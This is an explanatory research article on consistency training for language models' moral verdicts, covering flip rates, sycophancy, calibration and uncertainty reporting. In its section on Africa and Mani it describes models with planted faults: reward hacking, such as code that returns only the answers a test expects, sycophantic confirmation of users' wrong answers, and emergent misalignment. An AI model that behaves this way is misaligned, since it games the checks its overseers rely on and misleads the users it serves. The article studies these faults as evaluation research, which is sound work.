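Training can halve the rate at which a model's verdicts flip without improving its moral judgment. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw this in Gemma-4 4B, the small model that reversed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas when the options swapped places. They had rewarded the model for arguing well, on the premise that this would also improve its judgment, and had not set out to make it consistent.

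### Rewarding good arguments

The training dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger Gemma model found 185 conflicts between two duties in these novels and wrote each conflict as logical statements. A solver, a program that checks such statements for contradictions, kept the 156 in which a person could fulfil either duty but not both. Each prompt paired one of these dilemmas with one of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, for a total of 780 prompts.

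For each prompt, training went through three steps:

1. The model wrote eight answers, all arguing from the assigned theory.
2. The same model, now acting as judge, compared every pair of answers for the quality of the argument, in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
3. Each answer earned a score from its wins, losses and ties, with a penalty for being longer than the others. Reinforcement learning then made answers more likely if they scored above the average of the other seven.

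The model was never shown a correct verdict, and it mostly learned a style. On its second pass through the dilemmas, it used "must" and "should" much more often than on its first, wrote shorter sentences, and used "because" and "though" less often.

### Fewer flips, same sycophancy, lower accuracy

The researchers then tested the model on MoralChoice and two other benchmarks. *ELEPHANT* (2025) uses everyday advice posts to measure how much a model protects its user's self-image. Its test of moral sycophancy presents the same conflict from each side. In one post, a user asks whether they were wrong to get angry with their mother, who went out for drinks without making dinner. A model sides with both people if it tells the user they were in the right and tells the mother the same when she describes the evening. *ELEPHANT* also measures framing acceptance, which means accepting the user's description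 of a situation without challenging it. *MORABLES* (2025) asks a model to choose the moral of a fable.

The last column of the table shows the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt.

| | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when options swap, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Verdict flips when options swap, clear dilemmas | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
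| Sides with both parties (moral sycophancy) | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Hedges its advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Chooses the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | No comparable run |

The fall in flips is too large to come from the choice of dilemmas. On 680 ambiguous dilemmas, the 95% Wilson interval for the flip rate is 11.9% to 17.1% before training and 5.0% to 8.7% after. However, option order may matter as much as it did before, because some flips are sampling noise and a more decisive model produces less of it. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer 92.2% of the time regardless of option order. With one draw per order, it would still flip on 14.4% of dilemmas. If it gave that answer 96.6% of the time, it would flip on 6.6%.

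Training hardly changed moral sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) observes that siding with both parties is inconsistent because the two verdicts contradict each other. The model therefore became more consistent when the options were reordered but not when the narrator changed. The gain under reordering also depended on the task, since the trained model became less consistent when it judged pairs of other people's arguments.

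Framing acceptance rose only slightly, from 5.2% to 7.5%, and those figures come from each model scoring its own replies. A larger Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, which stayed fixed during the experiment, scored the same replies and found a rise of 4.3 points (95% interval 1.5 to 7.0). But it flagged 54.3% of the original model's replies, ten times as many as the original model had flagged itself, and the two judges barely agreed on individual replies. These results are credible evidence that framing acceptance rose, but not of how much it rose or how common it is.

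Accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 points, with an interval of 1.5 to 4.8. Choosing a fable's moral requires reading comprehension as well as judgment, and only one answer per fable counts as correct. The score may also depend on how the question is framed, since *MORABLES* reports that even the best models contradict their own answers roughly 20% of the time when the framing changes. The fall is therefore weak evidence that moral judgment got worse, but the test gives no sign that it improved.

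De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that both changes occur because the reward favours reaching a verdict, and the easiest premise to base a verdict on is the one the user supplied. They have not tested whether framing acceptance and decisiveness rise together during training.

### Two changes to the training

The main run applied the reward only to the visible answer, not to the reasoning the model writes before it. The Unmasked ablation applied the reward to both. The Synthetic ablation replaced the literary dilemmas with model-generated ones. The table shows how each ablation differed from the main run in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

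| | Unmasked | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips, ambiguous dilemmas | +0.7 (−1.3 to 2.8) | +1.0 (−0.9 to 3.1) |
| Moral sycophancy | +3.7 (1.2 to 5.9) | +4.6 (2.6 to 6.9) |

Both versions kept nearly all of the gain in consistency and sided with both parties more often than the original model did. So neither the novels nor the hidden reasoning can explain why consistency improved but judgment did not.

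Unmasked recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points of accuracy lost on the fables, but it accepted the user's framing on the posts more often than the main run did, by 5.8 points. Its longer reasoning on these posts did not protect it from slanted premises.

The researchers trained each version only once, so their intervals reflect the choice of test questions but not how results might vary somewhat if the training were repeated. The same pattern appeared in three runs, which is reassuring, but all three used the same small model and the same kind of reward.

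### Four examples instead of training

Adding four examples to the prompt reduced flips on MoralChoice to 2.1%, a bigger improvement than training achieved. Framing acceptance on *ELEPHANT* rose to 29.0%, but with a different prompt. The MoralChoice examples showed how to answer alike under different framings, while the *ELEPHANT* examples showed how to avoid sycophancy. It is therefore unclear whether the examples that reduced flips also made the model accept more of its users' premises.

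The *ELEPHANT* examples show that reducing one fault can worsen another. They cut moral sycophancy from 45.3% to 26.8%, but framing acceptance rose more than fivefold. Four random examples did worse, with 48.8% moral sycophancy and 81.4% framing acceptance.

The MoralChoice examples also made the model worse on clear dilemmas. It called 32 of 587 irresolvable, compared with 5 when it had no examples. With random examples, it called 103 irresolvable, even though flips on the ambiguous dilemmas fell to 4.3%. A developer who checked only the ambiguous dilemmas would have considered the random examples a success.

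### Consistency training on models with known faults

If a model already has a fault, training it to agree with itself could make the fault more stable. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by putting the faults in on purpose. They used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and created 108 faulty versions. Three of their faults matter here:

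- **Reward hacking** means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that returns only the answers a test expects.
- **Emergent misalignment** means harmful behaviour on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, in this case risky financial advice.
- **Sycophancy** here means confirming a user's wrong answer.

Next, the researchers had each faulty model answer new prompts, used a consistency method to turn the answers into training data, and fine-tuned the model on that data. Two of the seven methods, BCT and ACT, instead trained the model to respond to a prompt containing a cue as it did to the same prompt without the cue. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often models of up to 20 billion parameters showed each fault.

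| Method | Training target | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The most probable of three replies | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | The best of three replies, as ranked by another model | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view | Replies that agree across answer formats | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | The model's revision of its own draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 |
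| Self-rewarding | Replies with the model's own score attached | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 |
| BCT | Answers to the plain prompt | −48.5 | −17.5 | +10.0 |
| ACT | Hidden states for the plain prompt | −55.2 | −17.2 | +18.8 |
| Control | One reply, with no selection | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

Reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. A fourth fault, reliance on a misleading word in restaurant reviews, fell in half of the runs. These shares somewhat overstate the harm, because a run with no change counts the same as one where the fault increased. The averages are a better guide, although runs varied a lot. For sycophancy, the standard deviation between runs was 12 to 17 points for the first five methods.

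The large drops under BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models. On MMLU's four-option exam questions, models averaged 25.7% after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, close to the 25% they would get by guessing. A model that can no longer answer exam questions may also be unable to exploit a scoring rule. However, the exam scores need checking, because the same 482 runs for the other five methods average about 52% when Africa and Mani group them by method and about 33% when they group them by model.

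BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in earlier experiments, which began with models that mostly behaved well when the prompt contained no cue. Irpan and colleagues describe this starting point as an assumption of the approach. Africa and Mani argue that their own models were already sycophantic, so the replies to plain prompts were sycophantic too. This doesn't fully explain the result, because their example of a plain prompt only asks for a calculation and gives the model no opinion to agree with.

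The results depended heavily on the starting model and its size. Averaged over the first five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The overall average therefore overstates the risk for developers who start from an instruction-tuned model. In ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking never fell and rose by 23.0 points on average, whereas emergent misalignment fell every time. Tests on a small model may therefore be a poor guide to how a large one will behave.

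### When choosing the highest-scoring answer spreads a fault

Several of these methods draw a few replies and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove when this makes a fault more common. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a reply with score $s$ shows the fault, and let $S_{\max}$ be the highest score among $k$ independent replies to the same prompt. Then

$$P(\text{the kept reply shows the fault}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\eta(S_{\max})\right]$$

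The highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single random score. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the highest-scoring reply is therefore at least as likely to show the fault as a random one, and drawing more replies cannot lower that probability. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, selection cannot make the fault more common.

Suppose each reply's score is the model's confidence in it. Half of the replies score high and half score low, and 40% of all replies side with the user without good reason. The table shows what happens when the model is more, equally or less confident in those replies than in the rest.

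| Replies drawn | Fault in 60% of high-scoring and 20% of low-scoring replies | Fault in 40% of both | Fault in 20% of high-scoring and 60% of low-scoring replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 55% | 40% | 25% |
| 8 | 60% | 40% | 20% |

With three draws, at least one reply scores high 87.5% of the time, so the first result is $0.875 \times 0.6 + 0.125 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. A developer can check for this before any training by sampling replies, marking those with the fault, and comparing the fault rate at high and low scores.

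In the experiments, the scores were only weakly related to the faults. For one 70-billion-parameter model, the share of replies that hacked the reward ranged only from 47% to 56% across ten score groups. Picking the highest-scoring of three replies raises the average from the middle of the ranking to about the 75th percentile. Even if the fault rate changed steadily by 9 points across the ranking, this selection would change it by only about 2 points, which is too little to explain changes of 20 points or more.

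The ablations suggest that the improvement came mainly from training on the model's own outputs. Africa and Mani varied the number of candidate replies from 1 to 16 for reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B. Training on a single reply, with no selection, reduced reward hacking most with two of the three methods and nearly as much as the best setting with the third. In the control, which trained on the model's single most likely reply, reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%.

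Sycophancy is the exception. It barely changed on average in the control but rose under four of the five methods that selected, filtered, revised or scored replies, which suggests that those extra steps contribute to the rise. The evidence is thin, because only multi-view training differed significantly from the control (7.2 points, p = 0.042), and most of the methods also sampled more randomly than the control did.

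Africa and Mani propose that consistency training removes unstable faults and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacks varied widely. When models of two sizes answered the same prompts, their replies differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The explanation fits the smaller models, but it fits the larger ones only if reward hacking becomes a stable habit in them, which the researchers suggest but did not test.

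### From arithmetic to moral questions

Africa and Mani studied sycophancy in arithmetic. They trained models on about 20 problems in which a user gives the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. They then had users give wrong answers, such as 8 for 48 and 18, whose greatest common divisor is 6. A model that agreed was clearly at fault, but agreeing with a user about a family quarrel may be a fault, a reasonable judgment or a response to the user's own wishes.

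A model's sycophancy on facts also poorly predicts its sycophancy on moral questions. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested nine models on factual and moral questions with two options, adding remarks that experts or most people favoured one answer. Under misleading pressure, Llama-3.2-1B abandoned correct factual answers 67.9% of the time, but moral answers that matched the benchmark only 11.5% of the time. GPT-4o-mini did the reverse, abandoning 33.4% of its factual answers and 68.2% of its moral ones.

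Kim and Flanigan also compared pressure towards the benchmark's answer with pressure away from it. On factual questions, models accepted helpful pressure more often than misleading pressure, by an average ratio of 1.58. On moral questions the ratio was 1.04, which they interpret as a failure to distinguish right pressure from wrong. But before any pressure, the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. If the benchmark's answers were unrelated to the models' own views, the ratio would be close to 1 however the models responded to pressure. Even GPT-4o scored only 48.6%, so the question format or the labels may be at fault.

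Africa and Mani's results therefore show that consistency training can strengthen a model's tendency to agree, but not how much it would do so for moral advice. The closest evidence is from the DeepMind study, where the change in the instruction-tuned model's sycophancy ranged from a 1.3-point decrease to a 3.3-point increase across the three runs. However, that training rewarded arguments rather than agreement between versions.

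### What to measure before and after training

A model can also become consistent by giving the same answer to everything. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked models whether a household should vote for cleaner water at a yearly tax of $20 to $3,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended "yes" in all 600 draws for a household earning $75,000. When they instead asked for the most a household earning $100,000 should pay, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. They always listed "No" before "Yes", so a bias towards one word or position might explain the votes. Whatever the cause, repeating the same question would have shown perfect stability. The problem appeared only because they also varied the tax, which should have affected the answer.

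Developers can run these tests on the original and the trained model, using the same questions for both:

| Measure | How to run it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Flips in the trained framing family | Ask each version at least twice to estimate noise | Only the noise has fallen |
| Flips in other families | Reorder, reword, negate and change the narrator | No change, or more flips |
| Siding with both parties | Tell each conflict from both sides | The share stays level or rises |
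| Accepting a slanted premise | Use posts whose premise readers agree is doubtful | The share rises |
| Influence of the user's opinion | Add a remark in favour of each action in turn | The gap between the two answers stays or grows |
| Response to relevant facts | Add a fact that should change the verdict | The verdict changes less often |
| Accuracy | Use clear dilemmas and a general exam | Scores fall |
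| Declining to choose | Count refusals and "irresolvable" on clear dilemmas | The share rises |
| Answers to plain questions | Average the answer probabilities over both option orders | They shift strongly towards one action |

The table should include a control model trained on its own unselected replies, because that training alone changed several faults in Africa and Mani's experiments. Where a test needs a judge, the same outside judge should score both models, and people should check a sample of its scores. Developers should train several times if they can, and repeat the tests on the full-size model they intend to release.

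Small tests can miss losses as large as those in the DeepMind study. If 15 of 300 answers become wrong after training and 6 become right, accuracy falls by 3 points, but a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.08. Developers should decide in advance how large a loss they would accept on each measure, and use enough questions for the confidence interval to rule out a larger one.

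## Whether enforced consistency hides uncertainty

When a model reverses its verdict because the options changed places, the reversal at least shows that the verdict is unsettled. After consistency training, the same test shows one steady answer, and a researcher may conclude that the model finds the question easy. The worry rests on three premises:

1. Framing tips a verdict most easily when the question is close for the model, so disagreement between versions is evidence of a close question.
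2. People who see the disagreement can treat the answer with more caution.
3. Consistency training removes the disagreement without giving the model better grounds for its answer.

If all three hold, the training removes a useful warning.

### Whether flips mark close questions

The DeepMind study directly tests premise 1. Before training, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues checked whether their Gemma judges agreed with people about which of two arguments was better, using 15,000 pairs of arguments on 15 topics. Each argument had a quality score from 0 to 1, based on the share of crowd workers who rated it well. The gap between two scores shows how strongly people preferred one argument. The judges saw every pair in both orders.

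| | Small judge (4B) | Large judge (31B) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference flips with order, evenly matched pairs (gap up to 0.25) | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| Preference flips with order, clear pairs (gap above 0.75) | 22.7% | 2.6% |
| Steady preference matches people's, evenly matched pairs | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Steady preference matches people's, clear pairs | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Judge declares a tie, all pairs | 3.6% | 0.4% |

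The large judge is much more likely to flip on close pairs. If half of a set of pairs were evenly matched and half were clear, 86% of its flips would fall on the evenly matched ones, compared with 61% for the small judge. Flips unrelated to closeness would give 50%. The small judge's 22.7% flip rate on clear pairs must come largely from something other than closeness, most likely a bias towards one position.

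Most close questions also produce no flip. The large judge kept the same preference in both orders on 83.4% of the evenly matched pairs, but those preferences matched people's only 57.1% of the time. A stable verdict is therefore weak evidence that the question was easy, even before any training.

The row for ties supports the worry. The judges could have declared the arguments equal but almost never did, so flips were almost the only sign of their indecision. Removing the flips would remove nearly all evidence of it.

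Training the small judge for a different purpose also changed how often it flipped. After the researchers rewarded it for arguing well, it flipped on 38.5% of all pairs, up from 29.9%. On the pairs it resolved both before and after training, it agreed with people about as often as before (82.2% against 82.4%). A raw flip rate can therefore change a lot without a matching change in how well the model judges.

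The flips in the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva don't show that framing has more effect on unsettled dilemmas, so they don't support premise 1. Rewriting flipped more verdicts on dilemmas where repeated runs already disagreed, but noise alone can produce that pattern. The researchers measured disagreement between runs by normalized entropy, which is 0 when every run gives the same verdict and 1 when the verdicts spread evenly over all five categories. At an entropy of 0.4, their fitted curves put the flip rate at 35% to 55%. If verdicts at that level fall into two categories, they split about 65 to 35, and two runs on identical text would differ 45% of the time, which is within that range.

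When repeated runs of a dilemma nearly always gave the same verdict (an entropy of 0.05), noise would flip only about 3% of verdicts, but the fitted flip rate after rewriting was 15% to 25%. Changing the point of view flipped 17.2% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, even though its average entropy was only 0.043. Across the four models, entropy on repeated runs correlated with flips at 0.23 to 0.49, so it explained only 5% to 24% of the variation in flips.

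Better evidence comes from the study's reasoning models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva searched their written reasoning for signs of rechecking, such as testing a conclusion against the stated facts. When a model rechecked its conclusion under all three layouts of the instructions, its three verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked. Different models also tended to recheck on the same dilemmas, which suggests that part of the instability comes from the dilemmas themselves, although rechecking is only a rough sign of doubt.

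### Who sees the warning

Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because most users never see the model's answer change between framings. Only researchers, auditors and unusually careful users ask several versions of a question. Someone with a question about a family quarrel asks a chat assistant once. If the model answers each version confidently but its answers conflict, two people who describe the same quarrel differently get opposite advice, and neither is warned.

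Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, argue that models with inconsistent moral answers confuse users and lose their trust. They gave 11 models 50,000 moral questions, made by paraphrasing 10,000 originals, and compared the rules of thumb behind the answers. The best model scored 0.681, where higher values mean more consistency. The score counts differences between the rules as inconsistency even when the question is close, so it does not distinguish uncertainty from carelessness.

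Consistency training changes the advice that users receive as a group. Suppose a model recommends moving an elderly parent into a care home in 60% of framings and keeping them at home in the rest. If training makes it always recommend the care home, every family in that position gets the same advice. If that advice is bad, all of them are affected, and a researcher comparing conversations will not see the other recommendation.

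### Uncertainty within and between versions

The effect of consistency training on a model's uncertainty depends on whether that uncertainty lies within or between versions of a question. For MoralChoice, Scherrer and colleagues split the total entropy of the averaged answer $\bar p$ into these two parts. The within-version part is the uncertainty a researcher could find by repeating one version many times. The between-version part appears only when the model's answer probabilities differ across versions.

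Suppose two hypothetical models each respond to several versions of a dilemma with two actions. Model A gives each action a probability of 0.5 in every version. Model B gives action 1 a probability of 1 in half of the versions and action 2 a probability of 1 in the other half. For both models, each action's average probability is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. The table also shows two ways of training model B to be consistent. Flips and L1 distances compare one version from each half.

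| | Within versions | Between versions | Flips, one sampled answer per version | Flips beyond sampling noise | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 bit | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 bit | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Model B, trained to choose action 1 with certainty | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, trained to give 50/50 in every version | 1 bit | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Training model B to certainty makes it perfectly consistent but removes its uncertainty. Training it to answer 50/50 instead moves the whole bit of entropy from between versions of a question to within each version, so the uncertainty remains and anyone who repeats a question will find it. More generally, if the model learns the average $\bar p$ for every version, each version has entropy $H(\bar p)$, the between-version part is zero, and the total is unchanged.

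Training can therefore remove flips without removing doubt. In the earlier example, the model had a preference for action 1 worth 0.4 in log-odds and a position bias of 1.0, which gave probabilities of 0.80 and 0.35 for action 1 in the two orders. Removing the bias gives 0.60 in both orders, so the verdict is steady and visibly close. Raising the preference to 3.0 and keeping the bias gives 0.98 and 0.88, which also stops the flip but hides the doubt, because the model now appears sure of an answer it had barely favoured. Premise 3 holds in both cases, since neither change gives the model better grounds for its answer.

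The same split has a different meaning when the average is taken over different dilemmas. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) applied the split to 32 open models choosing whom a self-driving car should spare. They used dropout, randomly switching off part of each model's attention mechanism while it answered. At the higher of two dropout settings, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to people's preferences.

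Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence makes models agree better with people, but their own breakdown of total entropy casts doubt on this. Total entropy rose because answers varied more from one scenario to another, while the models' average uncertainty about a single scenario hardly changed. Variation between scenarios is also desirable, unlike variation between versions of one scenario, because a model without it would give the same answer to every dilemma.

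### Which measure and which target

A developer who selects models by the flip rate of sampled answers will favour false certainty. In the table, model B scores 0% if it is trained to be certain and 50% if it is trained to stay uncertain. In the less extreme example, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.35, single draws flip 59% of the time. Training both versions to the average of 0.58 reduces this only to 49%, because two draws from an almost even split often differ. Training both to 0.99 reduces it to 2%.

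Subtracting the noise measured by repeating each version corrects this unfairness. For the model trained to 0.58, the remaining 49% disagreement is all noise, so the corrected figure is zero. Comparing probabilities directly, as L1 distance does, gives the same result. But none of these measures penalizes false certainty, since a model at 0.99 in every version also scores zero, so the developer has to report total entropy alongside the consistency score.

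Counting flips at temperature zero doesn't penalize a model that is split 58/42 between two actions, because it recommends action 1 every time. Users then see no sign of doubt. At a higher temperature, 42% of them would get the opposite recommendation, possibly with equal confidence. So even if the model's probabilities are right, its reply should say that the choice is close. DeepMind's argument training sharply reduced hedging in advice, but the model recognized ambiguity slightly more often on the ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas (19.1% against 16.0%).

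As with BCT, training on majority replies pushes a model towards certainty, while training on randomly drawn replies does not. This depends on the loss being proper, which means that its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose 60% of the sampled targets favour assisting. The expected log loss is 0.67 nats for a model that assigns assisting a probability of 0.6 and 0.98 nats for one that assigns it 0.9. If the developer replaces every target with the majority answer, the losses become 0.51 and 0.11, which favours the overconfident model.

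*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports a similar pattern in three models based on Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies, both trained with proper losses, were better calibrated than a version trained by direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another without using a proper loss. Rewarding the reply a judge likes best may also worsen calibration. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to do so, though, since rate matching rewards a model for reproducing a reference frequency rather than for being certain.

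A proper loss doesn't guarantee good calibration either. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that later training or fine-tuning made models slightly more accurate but gave them much larger calibration errors. To counter this, they keep an early copy of the model and penalize the later one for losing the uncertainty in the early copy's predictions and internal features. This method resembles the anchor to the original model in consistency training. It suggests saving the reference copy early, because an anchor taken from a model that is already overconfident will preserve the overconfidence.

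Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, also found that calibration got significantly worse after instruction tuning. They recommend label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the target answer to the alternatives, although they identify settings where it hardly works. It also has a drawback for value questions, because smoothing a two-option target from 1 to 0.95 adds the same doubt to "Should I stop for a pedestrian?" as to a dilemma about assisted suicide. Averaging the model's answers over different versions of a question adds doubt only where those answers were divided.

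### Calibration after consistency training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and take a weighted average of the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\right|$$

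where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall into bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ are the average accuracy and confidence there.

The most direct evidence on consistency training is encouraging. Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to score paraphrases alike, and calibration error fell by up to 40%, even though the training did not target calibration. They suggest that consistent scoring and good calibration reinforce each other, but temperature scaling reduced flips only because replies moved between groups.

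One of their examples shows a good outcome. A reply objecting to displays of the Mexican flag in the United States originally got a safety score of 0.21, and a version in pirate slang got 0.85. After training, the scores were 0.56 and 0.44. The label still flips, so the flip rate does not capture this improvement. But the scores are now both near 0.5 instead of confident and contradictory, which better reflects what the guard could tell about the reply.

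Low calibration error alone cannot rule out hidden doubt. Suppose 60% of the replies in a test set are safe and a guard gives every reply a 0.6 probability of being safe. Its calibration error is zero and it is perfectly consistent, but it cannot tell a safe reply from an unsafe one. Accuracy rose for five of Pinneri and Louizos's six guards, which makes such uniform scoring unlikely in their case. A developer still needs to check that the trained model's confidence differs between easy and hard questions.

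The larger obstacle for value questions is that calibration needs correct answers. The nearest substitute is how much people disagree, which gives a standard for how uncertain a model should be. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 real moral dilemmas with many human judgments on each. The models they tested reproduced the human judgments only where people largely agreed, and matched them much less well where people disagreed. In the self-driving car scenarios, people strongly favoured saving more lives but were unsure whether the car should act or stay on course. Kwon and colleagues found that most of their models were about equally confident on both issues.

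These results suggest that many models are already more certain than they should be. Training a model to match its own average across framings cannot correct this. If a model chooses the same action with probability 0.95 in every version of a dilemma that divides people evenly, the average is also 0.95. A developer could use the human split as the target instead, but that would treat moral questions as opinion polls, and the majority may be wrong.

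### Whether framing noise was ever uncertainty

One reply to the worry is that training away framing noise destroys no information, because the noise never reflected uncertainty about the moral question. A model may respond to the position of an option or to an unfamiliar phrase, and neither has anything to do with how closely balanced the moral question is.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) argues that a model can fail a factual question even though it knows the fact, because the benchmark's wording of the right answer was rare in its training data. Its method paraphrases each answer option and scores the option by its highest-scoring wording, so the model gets credit for knowing the fact in any form. That rule doesn't suit value questions, which have no fact to credit. If one action reaches 0.9 in its best wording and the other reaches 0.8 in a different wording, taking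 the maximum would select the first action and hide the disagreement between wordings.

A model's answer probabilities may also be poor measures of its uncertainty. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) used scientific problems for which the right degree of uncertainty can be calculated exactly. The entropy of the model's raw answer probabilities had a correlation of about zero with the calculated uncertainty. Grouping the answers by meaning and calibrating the probabilities raised the correlation to 0.742. Moral dilemmas have no exact figure to calibrate against. Shen and colleagues also found that the values they measured with survey questions correlated only weakly with how models rated actions in related situations.

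Some researchers instead use rewording to estimate uncertainty. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) does this by having ChatGPT paraphrase factual and mathematical questions. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) builds paraphrases into conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers designed to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. With six versions of each question, it ran 22.7 to 83.4 times slower than a single plain query. The guarantee of that chosen rate doesn't cover arbitrary rewriting that occurs only at test time, and the experiments mostly used English multiple-choice questions.

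Consistency training conflicts with methods that estimate a model's uncertainty from how much its answers vary across paraphrases. A model trained to answer paraphrases alike will do so on hard questions as well as easy ones, so these methods will underestimate its uncertainty. A team that needs both consistency and uncertainty estimates should estimate uncertainty with a family of framings it did not train on, and check the estimates after training against questions with known answers.

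Both sides can accept that a small preference flips easily. If option order adds the same bias to every question, flips occur wherever the preference is smaller than the bias, and the average probability already shows how small the preference is. What they dispute is whether disagreement between versions reveals anything further. A test would take questions with the same average probability, some stable across versions and some not, and compare them:

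| Comparison | If the disagreement reflected doubt | If it was only noise |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: error rate | Higher on the unstable questions | The same |
| Dilemmas: how much people disagree | More on the unstable ones | The same |
| Dilemmas: effect of adding a relevant reason | Larger on the unstable ones | The same |

Matching on the average is essential, since otherwise the unstable questions would be the ones with weaker preferences. None of the consistency-training experiments described so far on moral or political questions made these comparisons.

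Whether enforced consistency hides uncertainty probably depends on the framing family. An option's place in a list is irrelevant to the dilemma, and the small judge's flips show that this kind of bias can change verdicts even when the arguments are clear. Removing it loses little information if the average probability is preserved. A change of narrator, however, may bring out a relevant consideration. A model that blames the son when his mother tells the story, and the mother when he tells it, may be responding to two real claims. If so, training it to be certain of one verdict would discard information about the case along with the noise.

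### A reporting procedure

Developers can avoid much of this problem by recording the disagreement before they remove it:

1. **Measure the original model.** Ask each question in a balanced set of versions, repeat each version, and save the answer probabilities and the model.
2. **Split the uncertainty.** Report the average probability, the within-version entropy and the between-version entropy for each question.
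3. **Measure the treated model in the same way.** Include a held-out framing family.
4. **List the questions where total entropy fell sharply.** Have people read them and decide whether the new certainty is justified.
5. **Compare clear and ambiguous questions.** Entropy should stay higher on the ambiguous ones.
6. **Offer "too close to call" as an answer.** Report how often the model chooses it on clear and ambiguous questions separately.

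The table applies steps 1 to 4 to the example with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.35.

| | Average for action 1 | Within versions | Between versions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Trained towards its average | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Trained towards certainty | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Small samples distort the split. Even if wording had no effect, chance differences between versions would look like disagreement. With two actions and $R$ replies to each of $V$ versions, the between-version entropy comes out too high by roughly

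$$\frac{V-1}{2VR\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

unless the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Ten replies to each of six versions, the design Scherrer and colleagues used for ambiguous dilemmas, add about 0.06 bits. Fifty replies to each add about 0.01. Developers who can read the probabilities directly avoid this error.

An assistant that combines its answers to several versions of a question at run time and reports only the winning answer hides disagreement as thoroughly as training a model to be certain does. It could instead report that the choice is close, or that its answer depended on how it worded the question. A close choice may need more thought or more facts from the user, whereas an answer that changed with the order of the options is a reason to rely less on the model.

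A developer could also test whether the model can describe its own doubt. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a check in which a model predicts its chance of answering a question correctly and researchers compare that prediction with the model's accuracy over repeated attempts. Dilemmas have no answer key, so the developer could instead ask the model how often it would choose each action across rewordings, and compare the prediction with the saved record from step 1. If the trained model predicts "always" for a question on which the original was split, this shows that the doubt has disappeared from both its answers and its account of them.
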